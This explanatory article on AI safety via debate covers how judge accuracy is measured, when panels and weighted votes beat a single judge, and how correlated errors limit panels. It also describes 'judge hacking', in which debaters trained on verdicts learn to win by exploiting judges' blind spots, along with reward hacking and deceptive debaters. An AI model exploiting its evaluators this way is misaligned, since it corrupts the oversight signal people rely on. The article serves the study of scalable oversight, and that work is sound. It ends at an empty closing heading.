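# Judging AI Debates: One Human Judge, Panels That Vote, and Differences in Judge Competence

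## How a debate is judged and what can be varied

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks where people can no longer judge an answer just by looking at it. Most people can tell whether a robot has landed a backflip, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a long technical answer. The hope is that a second AI system, rewarded for finding the flaw, will point it out.

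In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of that, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no reply.

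The judge has changed sides twice in four statements, and the debaters have not discussed beaches or the price of flights. Irving and colleagues think this is fine as long as both debaters are strong. If each debater picks the best reply available, the one line of argument the judge sees is evidence about how all the others would have gone, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play a single game. This depends on the proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

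A verdict can be used to settle a question or as a reward in training. If it only settles the question, a wrong verdict produces one wrong answer. Irving and colleagues mainly had training in mind. The debaters play many games, training strengthens whatever wins, and afterwards users can ask for the answer without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in roughly this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's ratings supply the reward.) The model played both parts, solving a mathematics problem in one and arguing that the solution was wrong in the other, and a weaker AI model chose the winner.

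### How to score a judge

Nobody can say whether the judge of the holiday debate was right, because there is no answer key. The same problem arises for any question debate is meant for, since developers who had another source of truth would train on it directly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and experimenters have used this approach since. Judge accuracy is then the share of debates in which the verdict names the correct answer.

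It is hard to keep the judge from knowing the answer without making the task contrived. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge is almost no help because the stories are invented, and accordingly judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective puzzles, with one debater accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect.

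When judges already know something about the question, an oversight method can look better than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and concluded that the human evaluators probably owed part of their success to knowledge that the AI models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. One remedy is to ask judges for their answer before and after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about little-known technologies.

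Judges can also identify the truth from cues other than the arguments. For example, a human liar may hesitate or take longer to write. Michael and colleagues noticed that their dishonest debaters often took more time, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were submitted. An AI debater might not show these signs, so a judge who relied on them would do well in an experiment with human debaters but could do badly when judging AI debaters.

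Measured judge accuracy also depends partly on the debaters. If the dishonest debaters are bad at lying, honest answers win and the judges look competent. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experimenters to train debaters before measuring judges. This is expensive, and even trained debaters may miss a better dishonest strategy.

In early experiments with human debaters, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) aimed for the judge to reach the correct verdict in more than 90% of debates, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

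### Consultancy, the usual comparison

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the same judges would be without the second debater. Michael and colleagues provide this comparison with a setup they call consultancy. The judge still sees two possible answers but talks with a single adviser, whom the experimenters randomly assign to argue for one of them, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text in both setups and the difference in accuracy comes from having an opponent.

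Because the assignment is fifty-fifty, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time, and so will a judge who never does. To score above 50%, a judge has to tell good advice from bad.

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become its reward. If raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, that method teaches a model to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by telling the adviser to mislead in half the sessions, which also makes it a weak baseline. An ordinary AI assistant may be right much more than half the time, so a debate that beats consultancy may still not beat asking a good assistant and believing it.

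### The choices in a judging arrangement

A judging arrangement consists of who judges a debate, how many judges there are, and how their verdicts are combined. Experimenters have rarely varied it. Before Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, debate experiments used one judge per debate.

Judge selection varies most in practice. Michael and colleagues worked with 19 people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. Over several months, they took turns as debaters and judges, learned the correct answer after every debate, and competed on a leaderboard. Liu and colleagues recruited members of the public online for a session of about fifteen minutes with one practice round, and paid a 50-cent bonus for naming the right culprit. The literature calls both groups "human judges," but there is no strong reason to expect them to be equally accurate.

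Then there is the question of whether judges may speak. In the New York experiment the judge wrote to the debaters in every round, to ask a question or to tell one side what it still had to prove, and also decided when to stop. The scoring rule shaped that decision. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ending at once with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, while ending with 10% on it scores about −3.3, so another round was worth its small price to a judge in real doubt. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they actually believe. Irving and colleagues had imagined a different ending, in which the debate runs until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, precisely because a judge may feel sure too early, as in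 the case of Bali.

Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI about theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected an easy mistake. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and the organisers then showed the finished transcript to several other people. Everyone identified the honest debater. The topic had also changed, so this is hardly a controlled comparison, but it suggests that letting a judge ask questions can help. Questions are harder to allow with a panel, meaning two or more judges who see the same debate and whose verdicts count as one. If every member questions the debaters separately, the members end up judging different debates, so either one person has to ask on behalf of all or the panel has to read in silence.

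Panel members can vote without speaking to each other, or they can deliberate, which means discussing the debate before the final verdict. If they deliberate, the organisers have to decide whether the group must reach agreement. It also helps to collect a private verdict from each member before the discussion, as Carro and colleagues did, because otherwise nobody can tell what the discussion changed.

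The last choice is how to combine the verdicts. Under a majority vote, the answer with more votes wins. Under a confidence-weighted vote, judges who report more confidence count for more. Suppose two judges favour one answer with confidence 40 and 45 out of 100, and a third favours the other with confidence 95. The majority picks the first answer, but if the confidences are added up, the second wins by 95 to 85. Whether that is an improvement depends on calibration, the match between how confident judges say they are and how often they are right. When the verdict is used as a reward, it can also be a fraction instead of a single winner. Kenton and colleagues sampled their AI judge eight times per debate and used the average, so a debater with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25.

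### Random and systematic error

The kind of mistakes judges make determines which of these choices matter. Random errors vary from judge to judge and tend to cancel out in a vote. Systematic errors are those most judges make on the same question, so a vote preserves them.

Stopping a debate too soon is plausibly a random error, a lapse by one judge on one occasion. Michael and colleagues reviewed their judges' wrong verdicts and found that in a third of them the judge had ended the debate prematurely, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A second judge might well have asked for another round, but we can't check this because each debate had only one judge.

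Liu and colleagues give an example of the systematic kind. They took AI-written debates and rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, heavier with jargon, fallacious, or anchored on a piece of information from early in the debate. The evidence in the story stayed the same. Among 369 judges, each of whom read one debate, verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewriting was applied equally to true and false accusations. The experimenters used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes rhetoric preselected for effectiveness. A shift of this size can make most judges wrong when opinion is close to evenly split, but not when it is lopsided.

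Speaking order was associated with a larger gap in accuracy in the same experiment. Judges named the true culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Most judges were wrong in the second case, so adding judges from the same pool would probably confirm the mistake. The study used only four stories and kept the same order within each, so some of the gap may be due to two of the stories being harder rather than to speaking order.

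Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) puts the distinction in mathematical form. It treats human judgement as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Repeating the question reveals the most common answer, which removes the noise if that answer is correct. Otherwise, repetition only makes the wrong answer more certain, and the protocol has to reach the truth by asking different questions. The jury theorem, the classic result on majority votes, also concerns the difference between these two situations.

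### What Irving and Askell wanted to know

Amodei and Irving conceded in *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, that people might be poor judges, either because they are not smart enough or because they believe what they want to believe. A year later, Irving and Askell turned this concern into questions that experiments could answer.

Irving and Askell first asked how well people judge debates without being selected or trained for it. This is hard to answer because, even if the judge is chosen at random, training favours debaters who do well with that judge, whether by informing them or by exploiting their weaknesses. Irving and Askell guessed that debate might therefore improve the judgement of people above some threshold of ability and worsen that of people below it. They called this an intuition, and acknowledged that the threshold might differ so much between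 questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

Another open question is whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones. They could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. Ideally the test would work without an answer key, since there will be none in real use, but researchers need one to check whether the test works. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. This encouraged Irving and Askell to hope for similarly skilled "superjudges".

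That hope is only useful if the ability carries across subjects. Someone who judges debates about short stories well may not judge debates about chemistry well. Expertise often fails to transfer, but Irving and Askell thought that skill in weighing arguments might transfer better than knowledge. If that skill doesn't transfer, a judge's good record on questions with known answers is weak evidence of how well they will judge the questions that matter.

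They also asked whether teams that take a majority vote or discuss the answer together do better than individuals. They asked whether training helps, which questions people answer well, and which restrictions on debaters make judging easier.

The team question was still open in October 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, listed it among the research problems of its Alignment Project in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*. The Institute credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration but asks about human raters of AI outputs in general, including debate judges. It asks whether pooling the responses of several raters improves the training signal, and whether discussion before rating does. It also distinguishes two ways of using confidence to weight ratings. One gives less weight to choices a rater was unsure of, and the other gives less weight to raters whose confidence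 is a poor guide to their accuracy. Only the second would reduce the influence of a rater who is always certain and often wrong.

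## What probability theory says about one judge and many

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives the accuracy of a majority vote when judges make only random errors. It assumes that one of two possible answers is correct and that every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing it. It also assumes that judges err independently, so one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another errs. Finally, it assumes that judges vote for the answer they believe, rather than voting strategically as real jurors can.

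With three judges, the majority can be right in two ways. All three may be right, which has probability *p*³, or exactly two may be. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of these cases has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). Majority accuracy is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For judges who are right 60% of the time, this comes to 43.2% + 21.6% = 64.8%. The same counting works for any odd number of judges *N*. A majority needs at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 correct votes, so its accuracy is

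*P*(*N*) = Σ C(*N*, *h*) *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʰ,

where *h* runs from *m* to *N* and C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* judges out of *N*. Seven judges at 60% reach about 71%.

If each judge is right more than half the time, every added pair of judges raises the majority's accuracy, which approaches 100%, but if each is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero. Three judges who are each right 45% of the time have a majority accuracy of 42.5%, and a bigger panel would be less accurate.

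How quickly a panel improves as it grows depends on how accurate its members are. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that if thirteen judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, it takes about forty judges to reach the 90% accuracy that Barnes and Christiano wanted from a single judge.

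To see why one half is the dividing line, suppose two more judges join a single judge. They change the verdict only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The difference is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is 60%, going from one judge to three raises accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. In a larger panel, two more judges can change the verdict only when the existing majority is a single vote, and they again improve accuracy only if *p* is above one half.

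Adding a second judge does not improve accuracy. If a coin toss settles disagreements, two judges are right with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*, the accuracy of one judge.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, if every judge is equally accurate, the chance that a majority is right depends only on its margin in votes. When each judge is right 60% of the time, a 4–3 verdict is also right 60% of the time, so it is no more reliable than one judge's opinion. A 3–0 verdict is right 77% of the time and a 7–0 verdict 94%. A three-judge panel's verdict is therefore more reliable than one judge's only when it is unanimous, which happens in 28% of debates.

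Organisers could also spend the money on improving one judge. Three judges at 60% are as accurate as one judge at 64.8%, so if more reading time would raise a single judge from 60% to 70%, it would improve accuracy more than hiring two more judges at 60%. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) study this trade-off in *More, better or different?* for a committee with a fixed salary budget, which can hire many people briefly or a few people for longer.

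### Judges of unequal skill

Real judges differ in competence, but a majority vote gives their votes equal weight. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is much worse than the best judge alone. But if the judges' accuracies are 80%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the best judge alone.

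The two weaker judges can overrule the best one only by agreeing with each other. In the first panel, they correct the best judge's wrong verdict in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of debates and overturn a right one in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%, so the panel's accuracy is 10.8 points lower than the best judge's. In the second panel, they correct a wrong verdict in 9.8% of debates and overturn a right one in 7.2%, so the panel's accuracy is 2.6 points higher.

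The comparison leads to a general rule for weighting votes. Suppose both answers are equally likely before the debate and the judges err independently. By Bayes' theorem, a vote from a judge with competence *p* multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). A judge at 90% multiplies them by 9 and a judge at 60% by only 1.5. To combine several votes, one multiplies their factors together, which is the same as adding their logarithms. So the most accurate rule gives each judge the weight

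log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and picks the answer with the greater total weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived this result, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give it with worked examples.

With natural logarithms, the judge at 90% has a weight of 2.20 and each judge at 60% has a weight of 0.41. The two weaker judges together have less weight than the best judge, so the best judge should decide alone. In the other panel, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two judges together outweigh the third, so the ideal rule is an ordinary majority vote.

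The rule can also do better than both of these arrangements. Shapley and Grofman consider five judges, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the strong judges alone. The ideal weights raise accuracy to 92.7% by letting the two strong judges decide whenever they agree and having the other three break ties by majority vote.

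A small change in one judge's competence can change which decision rule is best. Shapley and Grofman show that if three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the 70% judge should decide alone. If training raises the first judge to 65%, majority vote becomes the best rule. The other two judges' weights stay the same, because a judge's ideal weight depends only on that judge's own competence. A judge at 50% has no weight, and one below 50% has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

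The same mathematics applies to votes weighted by confidence. Suppose one judge is 90% sure of an answer and two are each 60% sure of the other. Adding the percentages favours the pair by 120 to 90, while adding the log odds favours the single judge by 2.20 to 0.81. If the judges are well calibrated and err independently, adding log odds is correct, because being 90% sure takes much more evidence than being 60% sure. But it is riskier when judges are badly calibrated, because a judge who claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.6 whether or not the claim is justified.

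Majority accuracy also depends on how the organisers recruit judges. If they start with the best judge and work down, each new judge may be worse than the last, and majority accuracy can fall as the panel grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. It also describes a solution, which is to draw a new panel at random from the whole pool for each panel size. A random member of the 90%, 60% and 60% panel is right 70% of the time, so the panel's 79.2% is a large improvement for organisers who cannot tell which member is the most accurate.

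### When organisers have to guess who is good

The organisers can't set the ideal weights exactly because they never know exactly how competent each judge is. Rough guesses may be enough. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies a panel whose chair has to set the weights, as the chair of a scientific conference does with reviewers. The chair doesn't know how often each member is right, and estimates it from how often the member would agree with the chair.

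In one example, five members have competences of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The ideal rule follows the best member and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority. If the chair's own competence is only 60%, the best member agrees with the chair 58% of the time and the weakest members 52%. The chair therefore greatly underestimates how much the members differ, but still ranks them correctly. Under the resulting weights, the best member is outvoted only when all four others vote the other way, and accuracy is 89.8%.

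Abramowitz and colleagues also simulated panels whose members had competences spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Five members voting equally were right 89.7% of the time. Adding one chair from the same population to weight their votes raised accuracy to 93.6%, and more chairs didn't raise it further. Part of this gain came from having an extra person. When one of the five served as chair and only the other four voted, accuracy was 91.3%, still better than an equal vote of all five. But when the evenly spread competences started from a minimum other than 50%, giving up a voter to gain a chair lowered accuracy in almost all cases. A chair who is wrong more often than right harms the panel by giving good members negative weights and bad members positive ones.

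Organisers of AI debates would like to estimate judges' competence without an answer key. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem by Feld that offers a way to do this. If judges err independently, how far a judge's rate of agreement with the majority exceeds 50% is roughly proportional to how far that judge's competence exceeds 50%. The majority can stand in for the answer key because it is usually right, so agreeing with it is a sign of skill.

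This is encouraging for Irving and Askell's hope of finding good judges without knowing the answers, but it depends on the judges making independent errors. If a persuasive but false argument fools most of the panel on the same questions, a judge who isn't fooled will often disagree with the majority, score badly, and lose weight on the questions where the panel needed that judge.

If organisers can't estimate individual competences, it is less clear whether judges should vote equally or the panel should follow whoever seems best. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) assumes that only the general distribution of skill is known, and finds that following the most skilled member is far more likely to be the ideal rule than a simple majority is, especially in large panels. But this result measures how often each rule is ideal, not how much accuracy it loses when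 it isn't. That loss can be small, as with the chair in the previous example, who lost only 0.2 points by using the wrong rule. Organisers would also have to identify the most skilled member correctly.

### Questions that mislead most judges

So far we have assumed that each judge is equally likely to be right on every question. In practice, some debates are easy and others mislead most readers. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of being right on 60% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, and that judges still err independently on any given question. A single judge is then right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of the time. Larger panels have the following accuracies.

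| Judges | Easy questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 71.4% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 69.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

A panel of three judges is the most accurate here, and a panel of eleven is slightly less accurate than a single judge. Extra judges raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on misleading ones, but the gains run out long before the losses do. The first two extra judges raise accuracy on easy questions by 7.2 points, and the next two raise it by only 1.9 because it is already close to 100%. On misleading questions, the same additions lower accuracy by 4.8 and 3.5 points. As the panel grows without limit, its accuracy approaches 100% on easy questions and zero on misleading ones.

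An average accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't tell the organisers how well a panel will do. If judges were right 70% of the time on every question, a panel of seven would reach 87%, compared with 71% in the table. To tell these situations apart, an experimenter needs verdicts from several judges on the same debate, because one verdict on each of many debates gives the average accuracy but not how accuracy varies from question to question.

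Bigger panels can also be more accurate when some questions mislead judges. If the mix stays at 60% and 40% but judges are right only 60% of the time on the easier questions, one judge scores 52% and a panel of three scores 53%. Accuracy keeps rising with panel size towards the same limit of 60%. Panels have more room to improve on the easier questions than in the first example, so those gains last as long as the losses on the misleading questions.

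The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have a theorem that covers the second example but not the first. It requires competence to be a given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below, so 60% must be at least as common as 40%. The first example breaks this requirement because judges are at 40% on many questions and never at 60%. The theorem also requires judges to err independently once the circumstances of the case are fixed. Under these conditions, majority accuracy rises with panel size, but towards a limit below 100% if some cases are misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that limit is the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither answer.

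In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 63% with one speaking order and 41% with the other, which suggests that misleading debates are a realistic concern. Purely as an illustration, if debates were split evenly between the two orders and judges erred independently within each, a single judge would be right 52% of the time, a panel of three 53%, and an unlimited panel 50%.

When many questions are misleading, a narrow majority is a sign that the verdict may be wrong. In the example with the table, a 4–3 majority in a panel of seven is right only 44% of the time, while a unanimous one is right 96% of the time. Close votes are rare on the easy questions, so a close vote usually means the question is misleading. Organisers who knew the exact mix of easy and misleading questions could get more verdicts right by reversing the 4–3 ones. They won't know the mix, but they could treat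 4–3 verdicts as unsettled and ask for a longer debate.

### Why judges of the same debate make the same mistakes

The judges in the table never influence one another, but their errors are correlated. A judge is wrong 30% of the time overall. If one judge was wrong about a debate, the debate was probably misleading, so the chance that the next judge is also wrong rises to 50%.

Any panel that reads one debate has this problem, because its members all see the same speeches and quoted passages in the same order. If the honest debater forgets to answer a false claim, no judge sees an answer to it. Judges may also have similar educations or hold the same false belief about the subject. Private voting keeps judges from copying each other, but it doesn't remove these shared causes of error.

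In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model how such agreement arises. Each expert weights and combines the same pieces of information, then makes a random error. Experts agree more when the pieces of information point the same way, when the experts weight them similarly, and when their random errors are smaller. So a low correlation isn't always a good sign, since it can come from careless judges as well as from judges who think differently.

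The cost of correlation is easiest to calculate when judges give numbers that the organisers then average, such as the probability that the first answer is correct. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The average of *N* such judgements has an error variance of

*s*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*.

If *n* independent judges were averaged instead, the variance would be *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges,

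*n* = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives 9/3, so the nine are worth three independent judges. A hundred such judges are worth 3.9, and a panel of any size is worth less than four, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and found they can be surprisingly low.

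Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast annual advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure is probably too low, because the formula requires the correlation between their errors, and forecasts can also agree because they are all accurate.

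*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to votes instead of averages. Nine AI models labelled how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Human annotators were equivalent to more independent voters, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. That comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the correct label was whatever most human annotators had chosen. The study involved no debates.

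For majority votes, though, the effective number is only a rough guide. In the table above, the correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.29. By the formula, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones and seven are worth 2.6, yet the majority vote of seven judges is right less often than that of three. Adding judges brings the average judgement closer to what judges of that kind typically believe about the debate, which is the wrong answer when the question is misleading.

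The correlation also doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, again with a correlation of 0.29 between any two, their majority can be right anywhere from 55% to 85% of the time. At the low end, exactly two judges are wrong in 45% of debates and outvote the third, and all three are right in the other 55%. At the high end, exactly one judge is wrong in 45% of debates and is outvoted, all three are wrong in 15%, and all three are right in the other 40%. The majority's accuracy depends on how often at least two of the three judges are wrong together, and their individual accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine that.

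Kaniovski (2008) proves that, in one model of correlated votes, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy. In that model, adding jurors can reduce accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more jurors help. The paper also proves that in one family of cases, correlation has no effect on accuracy.

Judges can also become dependent by copying. Another theorem in Grofman and colleagues, due to Owen, assumes that every member of a group follows one opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. If everyone's competence is 60% and the probability of following is 20%, a large group is right only 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 60% of the 80% who vote independently are right, which is 48% of all votes, so the majority is wrong too. This is a reason to collect private verdicts before a panel talks, although discussion may also make its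 members more competent.

Correlation can also be negative, which helps the panel. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a judge picked at random is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent judges at 60%. A unanimous verdict from this panel is always wrong, because it includes the judge who is certain to be wrong. The case is artificial, but it shows why organisers might want judges with different weaknesses. Broomell and Budescu cite similar work by Robin Hogarth on averaged forecasts, in which adding an expert who disagrees usefully with the others can be worth more than adding a slightly better one who thinks as they do.

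Changing the judges does not change the debate they all see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts adding people who interpret the same evidence with adding people who each gather their own, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient. This suggests holding a separate debate on the same question for each judge. If an honest debater forgot a reply in one debate, that would mislead only one judge, but a false argument that worked in every debate would still mislead them all.

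## Verdicts as training signals: exploited weaknesses and the cost of extra judges

A false argument that fools most judges may be rare in ordinary debates, but it will not stay rare if developers train the debaters on the verdicts, because training reinforces whatever arguments win.

Suppose a judge is right in 95% of ordinary debates, but in only 10% of those where the dishonest side uses a particular kind of argument. If that kind of argument appears in 1% of debates, the judge's overall accuracy is 94%, and a test on a few hundred debates could easily miss the problem. If training teaches debaters to use it in half of all debates, accuracy falls to 52.5%, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

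Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. Because of this, a judge's average accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how reliable that judge will be during training. Organisers also need to know the judge's worst mistakes and how easily a debater can find them.

### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell guess that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, because the two kinds of judge reward different strategies. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow an argument without being able to invent it, can check it for consistency, and will give up a bias once someone points it out, so honesty is a good strategy. Weaker judges accept whatever confirms their beliefs and ignore evidence against them, so the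 best strategy is to appeal to their biases, and more skilful debaters will do this more effectively.

This resembles the jury theorem, but nobody knows where the threshold for debate lies, and there is no reason to expect it at 50%. Irving and Askell worried that it might differ from question to question, and thought there might be a very wide middle range of ability with no clear effect either way. They also didn't know which side of the threshold people are on.

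In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improves on consultancy only when the weak AI judge is above a certain level of capability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and did nothing for the other two. Whether the critic, the debater attacking the answer, was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers predicted which pairings would benefit, but the judge's raw capability did not. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of simply repeating them, which may require a minimum level of capability.

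These results only partly test the conjecture. Irving and Askell were thinking of debaters that have adapted to their judge through training, and the debaters in the paper were not trained that way.

### Systematic errors in unknown places

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for judges who are usually right but have unidentified weaknesses. It starts from an ideal procedure that would give a safe answer if people could run it in full. The procedure repeatedly splits a hard question into smaller ones until people can answer the smallest ones directly. Debate shortens this process because a person answers only the small questions that the debaters' dispute depends on.

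Repeating a question corrects for random errors. For systematic errors, Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. Alice then argues that a statement is true, and Bob, who gets an extra power, argues that it is false.

1. Bob marks a set of small questions on which he rejects the human answer. The set can cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
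2. If the debate turns on an unmarked question, the human answer stands.
3. If it turns on a marked question, Bob replaces the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her case holds up anyway.

Suppose the statement is false, but Alice would win an ordinary debate because people get certain questions wrong. If those questions make up no more than ε of the total, Bob can mark exactly those, substitute the right answers and defeat her. But Bob can also mark questions that people answer correctly. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally common questions, he can mark 100 of them, so a true statement that rests on one human judgement will lose. To win, Alice needs a case with enough separate supports that Bob can't overturn them all.

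Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a small question comes up, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject the human answer, and they reset him each time so he can't adjust to his earlier replies. They also test him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have worked out much of the strategy in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

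It is also unclear which questions ε should be measured over. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer almost every debate into that 1%. Organisers could instead measure ε over the questions that trained debaters raise, which they can observe. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly, and judge hacking would make that assumption false.

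Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in reply how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But many of the questions a judge would face have no answer key, so an experimenter can't count the errors.

Dai also worried that too few true statements would survive Bob's veto. Dai's example was a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with an infallible source of answers in place of the human. Because the questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, Bob could reject every one of them. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the source. The example assumes that Bob chooses which questions to reject after hearing the topic. Dai was unsure how much the analogy shows about human judges.

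Irving suggests two ways to choose ε. The first is to get better answers to a sample of questions by putting more resources into them, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and then see how often ordinary judges differ from those answers. This requires knowing which distribution of questions to sample from, which Irving admits is hard. The second, which Irving says "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the protocol starts to obstruct useful work and then lower it a little.

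Under the first answer, panels can be used to estimate ε. If single judges disagree with a careful panel on 4% of questions and the panel is nearly always right, then ε is about 4%. But if the panel shares some of the judges' mistakes, those mistakes don't show up as disagreements and the estimate is too low. From the second answer, organisers can work out how much protection they can afford, which may be less than they need.

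### The case for diverse juries

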